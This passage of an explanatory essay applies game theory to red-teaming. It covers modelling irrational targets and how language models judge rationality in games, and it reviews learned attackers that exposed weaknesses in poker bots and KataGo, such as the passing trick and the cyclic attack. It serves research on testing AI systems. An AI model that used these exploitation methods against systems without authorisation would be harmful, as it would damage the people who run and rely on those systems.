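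Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, call that resting point a quantal Nash equilibrium. They call the better plan a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, after games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and replies. They prove that, for any λ, there are zero-sum games in which the resting point earns less against a quantal opponent than an ordinary equilibrium strategy does. In those games, a best-responding attacker would do better to ignore the target's errors. In other games, the best plan includes a move that would be pointless against a rational opponent, because including it makes the opponent's blunder look less harmful to the opponent.

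In a quantal response equilibrium, the attacker makes errors too. In the A/B/C game with both players at λ = 1, the attacker plays C about 25% of the time, the target plays x about 10% of the time, and the attacker loses about 0.10 a round. The best plan against the same target would win 0.034 a round.

All this matters only if the target's error rate responds to what the attacker does. A frozen language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of how often the attacker has played C. If it plays x 30% of the time regardless, the attacker should always play C. The calculation applies better when the target has access to earlier attempts, or when its developers retrain it against the attacks it meets. It may also apply within a single message, if the target is more careful with requests that would obviously do great damage than with ones that seem minor. An attacker that only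 tries for the largest damage would then miss mistakes that the target readily makes when little seems to be at stake.

### Finding the best plan

In the A/B/C game the attacker's winnings have a single peak, but in other games they can have many. *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2020) constructs zero-sum games in which the number of peaks rises with the number of actions available to the target, and checks the pattern numerically for up to 100 actions. A method that only climbs from its starting strategy can get stuck on a low peak.

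Černý and colleagues' algorithm replaces the search with a series of easier problems. It picks a payoff p and checks whether any strategy earns at least p. If one does, it tries a higher p, and otherwise a lower one, until it has the best payoff to within a small margin. For logit opponents in sufficiently large games, they found that the uphill method could not match the algorithm's results even when run 153 times as long.

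They also prove that in a zero-sum game, the best plan against a quantal opponent never earns less than the value of the game. This guarantee doesn't hold in other games. In one of their examples, the planner earns −2.2 against a rational opponent and at most −2.26 against a quantal one. A target's irrationality can therefore hurt even an attacker that models it perfectly, if the attacker was relying on the target to pursue its own interests.

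Games with several moves are harder. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general when the opponent makes a fresh noisy choice at each decision, so we shouldn't expect an algorithm that solves every large game of this type quickly.

The 2020 paper by Milec and colleagues therefore tests shortcuts. One trains against an opponent that replies with logit errors some of the time and plays a best response the rest of the time, and the method adjusts the proportion during training. In a version of Goofspiel with nearly 100 million possible histories, this method won 2.41 more than the value of the game against a quantal opponent, while an approximate equilibrium strategy won 1.19 more. But a perfect opponent could have taken 3.85 from the method's strategy, compared with 0.12 from the equilibrium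 strategy. A tester can normally accept this weakness because nobody is trying to exploit the attacker.

The best plan is hard to find because the opponent's errors depend on how much payoff the opponent loses by making them. If the opponent's choice depends only on how its actions rank, such as choosing the best action 50% of the time and the second-best 30% of the time, ordinary self-play methods find the best plan in one-shot zero-sum games.

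A quantal response equilibrium might still be a useful goal for training, since a partner that plays one never completely stops making mistakes. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that a logit player behaves exactly like one that maximises its payoff plus a bonus for randomness, and the bonus shrinks as precision rises. They trained agents towards a version of this equilibrium in which the players also dislike risk. With unfamiliar partners, these agents held up much better than agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium. The tests used coordination games, though, so they do not show that the method would make a better attacker.

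This kind of equilibrium is also not always easy to compute. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, notes that in sequential games the standard calculation requires listing every complete plan a player could follow, and the number of plans grows exponentially. Hou's alternative uses sequences of moves. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, show that if players are sufficiently noisy and risk-averse, an equilibrium can be computed efficiently in any finite matrix game. Levels of noise and risk aversion in that range also reproduced people's average play in 13 two-player games to within 1%.

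### When people are the irrational side

The practical work on quantal opponents comes mostly from security games, in which a defender divides limited patrols among possible places to attack. Systems based on these games have helped plan patrols against poachers. The roles are reversed from red-teaming, since the defender does the planning and the error-prone player is a human attacker. In their paper on sequential games, Černý and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Yang and others as evidence that defenders can suffer huge losses if they plan for rational attackers but face irrational ones. This supports the general point that a planner should model its opponent's errors. It is weaker evidence of how much an AI attacker would gain by doing so, because a patrol plan has to work against whoever attacks, while a red-teamer can keep trying.

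*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of how precise people are in experiments. One estimate is λ = 7.6, and others range from 4 to 16, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Payoffs in the A/B/C game span 6 points, so 7.6 corresponds to about 1.3 there. Against a target that precise, the best attacker would play C only about 6% of the time and win less than 0.03 a round.

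Much more can be at stake when the game isn't zero-sum. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower, here the target, earns 1 from its good action and 0.9 from its bad one, whatever the attacker does. The attacker's payoffs are as follows.

| | Target plays its good action | Target plays its bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first option | 0.9 | 100 |
| Attacker's second option | 1.1 | −99 |

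A rational target never plays the bad action, so an attacker that expects a rational target takes the second option for an extra 0.2. But the bad action lowers the target's payoff by only 0.1, and at λ = 7.6 the target plays it about 32% of the time. The attacker then loses about 31 a round on average, when the first option would have won about 32. The first option is better as soon as the target errs more than about once in 1,000 rounds. An attacker that assumes a rational target loses the most by missing mistakes like this one, which barely affect the target's payoff but greatly affect the attacker's.

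Noise can also make a target easier to study. A quantal target chooses two actions about equally often only if it values them about equally, so its choices show how close its other actions are to the best one, whereas a perfectly rational target's choices show only which action is best. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker with m actions can work out everything relevant about a quantal target's payoffs from its replies to m well-chosen strategies, provided the attacker knows λ and sees the exact probability of each reply. With a rational target, the number of strategies needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. Language models might suit this approach unusually well, because testers can sample their replies repeatedly and developers can often read the probabilities directly.

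### Choices left to the modeller

Level-k predictions depend heavily on how the modeller assumes level 0 behaves. Camerer and colleagues assume it chooses uniformly at random, which they call "a placeholder assumption". In the number game, Zhang and Sarkar's level-0 player picks 70. If level 0 instead chose evenly from all 21 numbers, undercutting would rarely succeed, and level 1 would pick 70. Every later level's pick would also be one step higher, so a target that picks 68 would count as level 1 under one assumption and level 2 under the other. An attacker told only that its target is at level 2 wouldn't know whether to play 64 or 66.

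The choice of level-0 behaviour can also hide a failure. If the modeller assumes that a level-0 target in the A/B/C game always plays a, then a level-1 attacker plays A, a level-2 target switches to b, a level-3 attacker plays B, and nobody at any level plays x or C. It is hard to say what would count as an unthinking move for a language model in open conversation, and any behaviour the modeller leaves out of level 0 may never appear at higher levels.

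An attacker can't always infer a target's level from its behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar describe a simple bargaining game in which each player claims whatever it expects the other to leave. If level 0 claims some bundle of items, level 1 claims the rest, and level 2 claims the original bundle again, so levels 0 and 2 are indistinguishable. This ambiguity is harmless to an attacker facing a frozen target in that one game, but it becomes a problem when the attacker uses its estimate of the level to predict what the same target will do elsewhere.

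Quantal response has a similar weakness in λ, which researchers usually estimate from the behaviour they want to explain. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without tight limits on the form of the errors, the equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in a single game. Without those limits, a good fit is therefore very little evidence for the model. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes errors that are independent and identically distributed across actions, and that this rules out many patterns. The reply is fair for the logit version, but it shows only that the model can make testable predictions. An attacker also needs those predictions to be right about a game in which it hasn't yet seen the target play.

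λ may not carry over there. Haile and colleagues mention an experiment in which a single λ could not fit both players even within the same game. According to *Homogeneity Bias*, researchers who fit one λ to a mixed population should not expect their estimates to stay consistent across games. A language model could pose the same problem if it is careful about some kinds of request and careless about others.

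An attacker that plans for the wrong λ can do badly. In one sequential game that Černý and colleagues analyse, the best plan at λ = 0.33 is to play one action, and at λ = 0.83 it is always to play the other. In the A/B/C game, an attacker that plans for λ = 0.2 and meets a target with λ = 1 loses about 0.24 a round. If it plans for λ = 1 and meets a target with λ = 0.2, it still wins about 0.06, although the best plan would have won 0.17. So an attacker that can't measure λ risks less in this game by overestimating the target's precision, but it will then fail to exploit most of the target's mistakes.

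Even with a well-measured λ, a quantal response model assumes that players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. At λ = 7.6, a player is about 2,000 times less likely to choose an action with the lowest possible payoff than one with the highest. An attacker that plans with this model will put little effort into looking for such mistakes. If the target makes a ruinous mistake every time a certain situation arises, the attacker will miss it, even though its model allows for irrational targets.

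## How rational are language models in games, and how rational do they take others to be?

Language models now write attacks for red-teaming, and their targets are usually language models too. An attacking model has to predict how its target will respond, at least until it sees some responses. Most of the direct evidence on either role comes from laboratory games and gambles. Researchers state the payoffs in a prompt, ask a model for its move or forecast, and compare the answer with what people do or what theory recommends.

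### Guessing what people will do

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models the guessing game from Nagel's experiments, in which the player whose guess is closest to a set fraction of the average guess wins. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 scenarios taken from published experiments with people, with prompts that described the opponents. When the opponents were described as students from various faculties and the fraction was two-thirds, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, well below the average of about 37 in Nagel's experiment. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

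Comparing average guesses exaggerates the models' error, because the winning guess in this game is below the average. The table shows what the models guessed and roughly what a player should have guessed against the people in four of the original experiments, assuming a group of 18.

| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
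|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various faculties, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low in all four experiments. The two GPT models guessed too high in three of them, so if anything they underestimated those opponents, while Claude and Gemini erred in both directions. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a guess reflects both how well the model thought it was supposed to reason and how it expected others to reason.

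All five models adjusted to the description of their opponents. In one pair of scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 on average against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection, and 24.9 against people with low scores. But the models missed that in the two-player game, guessing 0 does at least as well as any other number, whatever the opponent picks. GPT-4o sorted the 500 answers to that version and found none that gave this as the reason.

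A study of gambles gives clearer evidence that models overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people would choose between options such as $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems with records of people's actual choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option with the higher average payoff (1 would be perfect agreement), while the correlation for people's choices was only 0.48.

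GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, a closer match than the rule's. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were much less rational (0.28) but also less accurate (0.48). When Liu, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices. The model could apparently describe a less rational chooser, but it did not describe people that way.

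People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, models from 2024 ranked 47 observed choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's, and both were close to the ranking you would get by assuming the chooser was rational. A human tester might therefore find a model's prediction plausible because the tester shares its bias.

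Newer models may evaluate games as if the players were even stronger. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared language models' estimates of games' expected payoffs with those of game-playing programs. GPT-5's estimates were close to those of a tree-search program, while the earlier o3's were closer to those of the Intuitive Gamer, a model meant to capture people's quick, shallow look-ahead. These similarities don't prove that either language model was simulating that kind of play.

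People can overestimate language models too. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person guessing game with a fraction of two-thirds. The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both picked 50. Any guess below 50 would have beaten the models, so overestimating them did the students no harm. Similarly, overestimating a target does an attacker little harm if many different attacks work, but a lot if the only attack that works is one it thinks too silly to try.

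### Replying to an opponent at a known or hidden level

Zhang and Sarkar tested whether models can work out an opponent's depth of reasoning and reply to it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with opponents at levels 0 to 9. One of their four games was the number game described earlier, in which players pick from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus for undercutting each other. The others were:

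- **An auction.** Two players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and a tie pays each player 6. Level 0 bids 0, and each higher level bids one more.
- **A bargaining game.** Two players each demand between 1 and 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the smaller demand earns 80% of its amount and the larger earns nothing. Level 0 demands 20, and each level up to 9 demands one less than the level below.
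- **A ring game.** Five players in a circle pick numbers from 1 to 20. Each earns the number picked, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. From level 0 up, the moves are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the language model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the rest. Zhang and Sarkar drew these moves from a quantal response model, so the opponents made errors. They set its precision λ to 1, 3 or 10, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Only the opponents at λ = 10 were about as precise as people are in experiments.

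The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. The last column, calculated from the payoffs and the formula for the opponents' moves, shows how a player that always made the most profitable choice would have scored.

| Game | Level described | 30 past moves, λ = 10 | Most profitable choices, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 49–91% | 81–91% | 80% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |
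| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Bargaining | 49–88% | 1–3% | 0% |

When the prompt described the level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy in every game. Against the deeper opponents, it usually played one level below the right one. In its written reasoning, it worked out each reply correctly but stopped one step too early. Every model was within one level of the right answer more than 80% of the time.

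The sharp drop in accuracy in two of the games when models have to infer the opponent's level may be misleading, because Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to the move the opponent would make without errors. In the bargaining game, a level 1 opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually demands slightly less the rest of the time. The answer marked correct, 18, earns about 5.9 on average, because it earns nothing when the opponent demands 18 or a little less. A demand of 15 earns about 10.5 on average but counts as wrong.

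The low scores in the auction and the bargaining game are therefore not good evidence that the models misread their opponents. In the auction, the most profitable bids would be within one level of the marked answer 90% of the time, and the models' bids did so 78% to 90% of the time. In the number game and the ring game, the models scored at least as well as a perfect player would have. They may sometimes have replied to the opponent's intended move when another choice would have had a higher payoff.

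Zhang and Sarkar report the separate results for λ = 1 and λ = 3 in their released logs. The paper's overall accuracy of 31.9% implies that accuracy at those two settings averaged about 5%. They attribute the drop to randomness in the past moves, but the scoring problem is also worse at these settings. At λ = 1, the answer marked correct in the number game is never the most profitable one.

The same problem affects one of the paper's more striking findings, that models facing a level-0 opponent described its behaviour correctly and then reasoned several steps too far. That opponent's past moves were random. Against random bids in the auction, the marked answer of 1 earns about 0.64 a round, while a bid of 10 earns about 1.45. A model that bid 10 would have made the best choice, but the paper would have recorded it as nine levels too deep. In the number game at λ = 10, models facing the deepest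 opponent picked 70 instead of the marked answer of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Picking 70 earns 70 for certain, while 50 earns about 68 on average.

A separate measure gives some idea of how readily models see others as strategic. When the models were given only past moves, nothing in the prompt suggested that the opponent was thinking about them. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the opponent was doing so in 6% of trials, Qwen in 28%, Gemma in 39% and DeepSeek in 66%. These claims were not entirely wrong, since nine of the ten opponents did choose their moves with some other player in mind.

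### What limits a model's depth

A player may stop after two steps of reasoning because it can't reason any further, or because it expects everyone else to stop after one. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models by their cognitive hierarchy levels rather than their winnings, because winnings also depend on the opponents and the game. A level fitted to a model's play estimates how many steps the model appears to reason, but doesn't explain why it stops there, and recent papers disagree about the reason.

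Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a model recalls a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and sticks to it. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, guesses mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest model guessed about 44.4 at every randomness setting. That is less than one step of reasoning if steps are counted from 50, as in Nagel's scheme. But 44.4 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it could be two steps from the top of the range.

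The main evidence that the level stays fixed comes from a ten-round game with four players. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A selfish player contributes nothing. In the human data, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Even when the prompt pointed out the last round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature (the setting for randomness). It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game but not to the round.

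These results fit Teo's account, but they don't show that the model was recalling anything. Instruction training also made the models contribute more from the start, so they may simply have tended to cooperate.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a theoretical paper with no new experiments, Teo (2026) argues that in well-known games, a model can draw on solutions in its training text and skip the calculation that people find hard. Models trained to reason at length do calculate, but their computing budget and the amount of text they can handle limit how far they get.

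Results from the ring game are evidence against the idea that models only recall answers. Zhang and Sarkar invented the game for their study, and a model can't solve it by continuing the pattern of the first few moves, which are 20, 17, 14 and 11. Subtracting 3 again gives 8, but the right move is 18. When told the opponent's level, Qwen and DeepSeek still found the right move about 86% of the time, and Gemma found it 71% of the time. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) similarly finds that models can give a best response at a chosen depth when told how their opponents reason.

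So at least some recent models can take many steps of reasoning if they know how many to take. When nobody tells them, deciding where to stop may be harder than the reasoning itself. Teo could still be right about the older Qwen models, which are smaller or less practised at long reasoning than the strongest models in these tests.

### Play that departs from the stated payoffs

The broadest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games. The models were fairly similar in strategic depth, with scores from 0.54 to 0.90, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

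In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Rational, selfish players who both know that the game lasts ten rounds defect in all of them. GPT-5 Nano came close to doing so. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Teo acknowledges that larger models can defect in the last round when the smaller Qwen models do not, but the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that size is not the only factor.

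Cooperating in the last round loses points, but it may not be a mistake. Developers train models to be helpful, and the points in a prompt may have little to do with what that training rewarded. An opponent that expects selfish play can still earn fewer points than it could have. In Affonso's version, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If a target starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move, an opponent that always defects earns 5 + 9 = 14 points over ten rounds, while one that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 27 + 5 = 32.

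An attacker can't safely assume that the next version of a model will play the same way. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. GPT-5.4, which is larger than GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Rationality is also easy to mismeasure. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier release of the same study. A length limit had cut some models off before they answered, and the scoring program had silently filled in a fixed move. This error produced 35.7% of the recorded moves in a word game.

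After the correction, they studied a bluffing game in which each player gets a secret number and can claim to have a higher one. The language models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. Assuming a fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

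Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore warn against treating a fitted λ as a model's level of rationality. If every payoff doubles and the model's choices stay the same, the fitted λ halves. λ also depends on how much randomness the tester allows when the model picks its words. An attacker that estimates λ in one game would need to correct for at least the payoff scale and this randomness before using it in another. The change in GPT-4o mini's bluffing suggests that even this might not be enough.

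### From small games to red-teaming

None of these experiments tested whether a language model writing attacks overlooks its target's sillier mistakes because it expects the target to be too sensible. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's overly rational predictions about gambles, but those predictions concern people, not other language models. The guessing game gives mixed results, and much of the apparent over-reasoning in Zhang and Sarkar's study may be good play that they marked wrong.

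The games are also much simpler than red-teaming. They have a short list of moves with stated payoffs, whereas an attacker can write almost anything and may lack information about what its target was trained to value. The models tested were prompted to play, not trained as attackers. Reinforcement learning could teach an attacker to predict the target's actual mistakes, whatever it predicted at first. The newest models tested are also older than the strongest models of late 2026.

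An attacker that can query its target also gets feedback, which should correct many of its wrong expectations about the target. At λ = 10, the models in Zhang and Sarkar's study mostly seem to have replied sensibly after seeing 30 moves, and an attacker such as GPT-Red can practise on a copy of its target.

But feedback can't correct an expectation that stops the attacker from trying an attack. Researchers could test for this by describing the same flawed target to an attacker as careful in some runs and careless in others, and checking whether the description changes which failures the attacker finds.

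## What have attackers trained against a fixed, flawed target found?

Researchers have tested attackers on frozen targets most thoroughly in poker and Go, where the attackers have exposed severe failures in some of the strongest programs of their day. In Go, one attacker learned in about a million games to exploit a weakness that KataGo still had after about 57 million games against itself. Learned attackers can therefore find the mistakes of irrational targets, but they have also missed weaknesses that other attackers later found in the same targets.

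### Local best response in poker

An earlier method from poker involves no learning. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested programs from an annual competition in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips. The programs' developers had approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes.

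The attacker, called local best response, has access to the target's strategy. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the target might hold, and updates these whenever the target acts. If the target raises much more often with two aces than with two threes, for example, a raise makes the aces more likely. The attacker then looks one action ahead. For each possible bet, it calculates how often the target would fold, and it assumes that otherwise both players will simply check or call until the end of the hand. When there is no earlier bet to match, a bet of size b is worth

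F × P + (1 − F) × (W × (P + b) − (1 − W) × b)

where P is the money already in the pot, F is the chance that the target folds, and W is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot holds 10, the target would fold half the time to a bet of 10, and the attacker would win 40% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 6. If the attacker's overall chance of winning is 50%, checking is worth 5, so it bets.

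This simple attacker won more than 3 big blinds a hand from every competition program in the test, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. In the competition itself, the top programs had finished less than 0.024 big blinds a hand apart, so those matches had shown almost nothing about how badly each could lose.

The attacker's winnings depended heavily on what Lisý and Bowling allowed it to do. The table shows these winnings, in big blinds per hand, against two programs. One was Hyperborean, a competition program. The other distinguished between all hands, but its strategy covered only bets equal to the pot or to all of a player's chips.

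| Attacker's options | Hyperborean (2013) | Program that tells all hands apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1.05 | −0.42 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, in the last two rounds | 4.04 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all four rounds | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 5.06 | 2.40 |

The attacker lost to the program in the last column with pot-sized and all-in bets, but won heavily with bet sizes that the program had not prepared for. A tester who stopped after the second row might have concluded that the program was safe. Even with the smaller set of bets, an exact best response would have won 0.09 a hand, so the attacker lost because it played poorly. Against Hyperborean, the attacker with 56 bet sizes in every round did worse than one that could only fold or call. It tended to bet big before it had learned much about the target's hand.

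### Why an attacker's winnings are a lower bound

No attacker that follows the rules can win more on average than a best response would. For a particular attacker α′ and a target strategy σ, therefore,

u(α′, σ) − v ≤ exploitability(σ)

where u is the attacker's average payoff and v is the value of the game. Apart from luck in the sample of games, an attacker's winnings can't exaggerate a target's weakness, but they can understate it by any amount. In Go, the value is a 50% win rate if the two players take each colour equally often. An attacker that wins 97% of its games shows an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. An attacker that wins 2% shows nothing either way.

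Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written poker rule with learning, in a method they call approximate best response. They freeze the target and train a neural network to beat it. The attacker searches a tree of possible continuations, using the target's strategy to choose the target's moves. In games with hidden cards, it also uses that strategy to work out how likely each hidden hand is.

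In small games, researchers could compare the learned attacker with an exact best response. One target was a program that had learned Leduc hold'em by reinforcement learning and played it badly. Against it, a near-equilibrium player won only about 30% of what an exact best response would win, while the learned attacker won 93%.

Each method also missed weaknesses that the other found. Local best response found 99% of the exploitability of a poker player that always calls, while the learned attacker found only 69%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% and local best response 65%. Local best response is a hand-written rule that assumes the target will call for the rest of the hand, which is exactly true of the player that always calls. Beating the random player requires planning several moves ahead, which the rule doesn't do.

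The learned attacker could also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained it against versions of a chess program from different stages of the program's training. It learned to exploit an early version but none of the later ones. They think it never beat the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. Even the full program could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, above level 5, so better play would very likely have beaten it and the attacker had simply not learned how.

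### Modelling KataGo as it really plays

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores what might follow, and each visit in the search adds one position to the tree. When the search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn, it follows the move with the highest value of

V + c × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average estimated value of the positions explored after the move, p is the probability that the network gives the move, N and n are the numbers of visits to the current position and to the position after the move, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula favours moves that the search has rarely tried. At the opponent's turns, ordinary search uses the same network to pick the move that looks worst for KataGo. The search therefore rates a trap as useless if KataGo would avoid it, and misses the trap if the network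 misjudges it.

Wang and colleagues instead used the target's own network to predict its moves, so their attacker's predictions included mistakes as often as that network made them.

The Go attacker began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the latest KataGo, a problem that probably made the chess attacker fail. It therefore trained first against older networks, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose, and later against targets with more search. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the attacker could learn something even from games it lost.

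### The passing trick and the deeper weakness

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, a setup about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by claiming one corner and leaving stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory, not by playing good Go. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, the stray stones stopped KataGo from scoring that territory, so the attacker won.

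Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had turned off its optional settings for human-style play, so its losses seem to be more than a technicality. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and its estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%. Timbers and colleagues' attacker found a similar exploit against their own Go program.

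Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the modified version. They trained a new attacker against it, which found a quite different weakness:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones form a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
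4. KataGo fails to see the danger and loses the whole ring.

Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. A human at KataGo's usual level would easily see the threat and save the stones.

The weakness predated the ban on passing. When Wang and colleagues removed the ban, the second attacker still won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used search, the attacker's results against the original network were as follows.

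| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. More search helped it, but not enough to be a practical defence. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, it did not find a correct move even with a billion visits.

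The first attacker had trained on the real target and still missed this weakness, most likely because it lost only one game in 1,048, so a reward for winning gave it little reason to try anything else. But the two attackers also differed in other ways. The second used about 100 times as much computing power, or 14% of KataGo's training budget. It also faced targets with search, against which the passing trick stops working, and that alone might have pushed it to find something new.

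Blocking a known exploit can also create a failure that the original target doesn't have. In Go there are local standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. The original KataGo passes in such a position, but the modified version couldn't pass, so it had to move and lose stones. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the modified version but lost to the original. Wang and colleagues could tell which failures the modification had created because they also tried each attack on the original target.

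### A good attacker can be a bad player

The attackers were very weak at ordinary Go. One author, a novice, beat both of them. The cyclic attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It may have played slightly below its ability because its search modeled human opponents as KataGo. Anyone screening attackers by general playing strength would still have rejected the one that exposed KataGo's worst known weakness.

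A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start. Several years later, in July 2026, the world's strongest professional, Shin Jin-seo, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, but he had a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. KataGo had trained on many cyclic positions between the two wins, so the opponents were not the same.

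### Which targets an attack works on

KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues could try each attack on older versions. The cyclic attack on the strongest network also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through training. It did much worse against a far earlier and weaker network, even though an earlier version of the attacker had regularly beaten that network. The team's expert suggests that the weak network survived by accident, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead and some of them happened to save the threatened stones.

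A tester can't assume that an attack which beats a strong model will also beat a weaker one. A simple attack can even work better than a trained one against the weaker model. The network from a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves and passed when passing would win. The passing attacker's win rate against the same network fell to about 22% as the attacker specialised in beating the newest network.

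An attack can also fail to transfer because of the attacker's limits, even when the new target has the same weakness. The cyclic attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another very strong Go program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it kept mispredicting their replies. But the human expert beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo. Both programs had the weakness, but the automated attacker was bad at exploiting it without further training.

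### When the attacker underestimates its target

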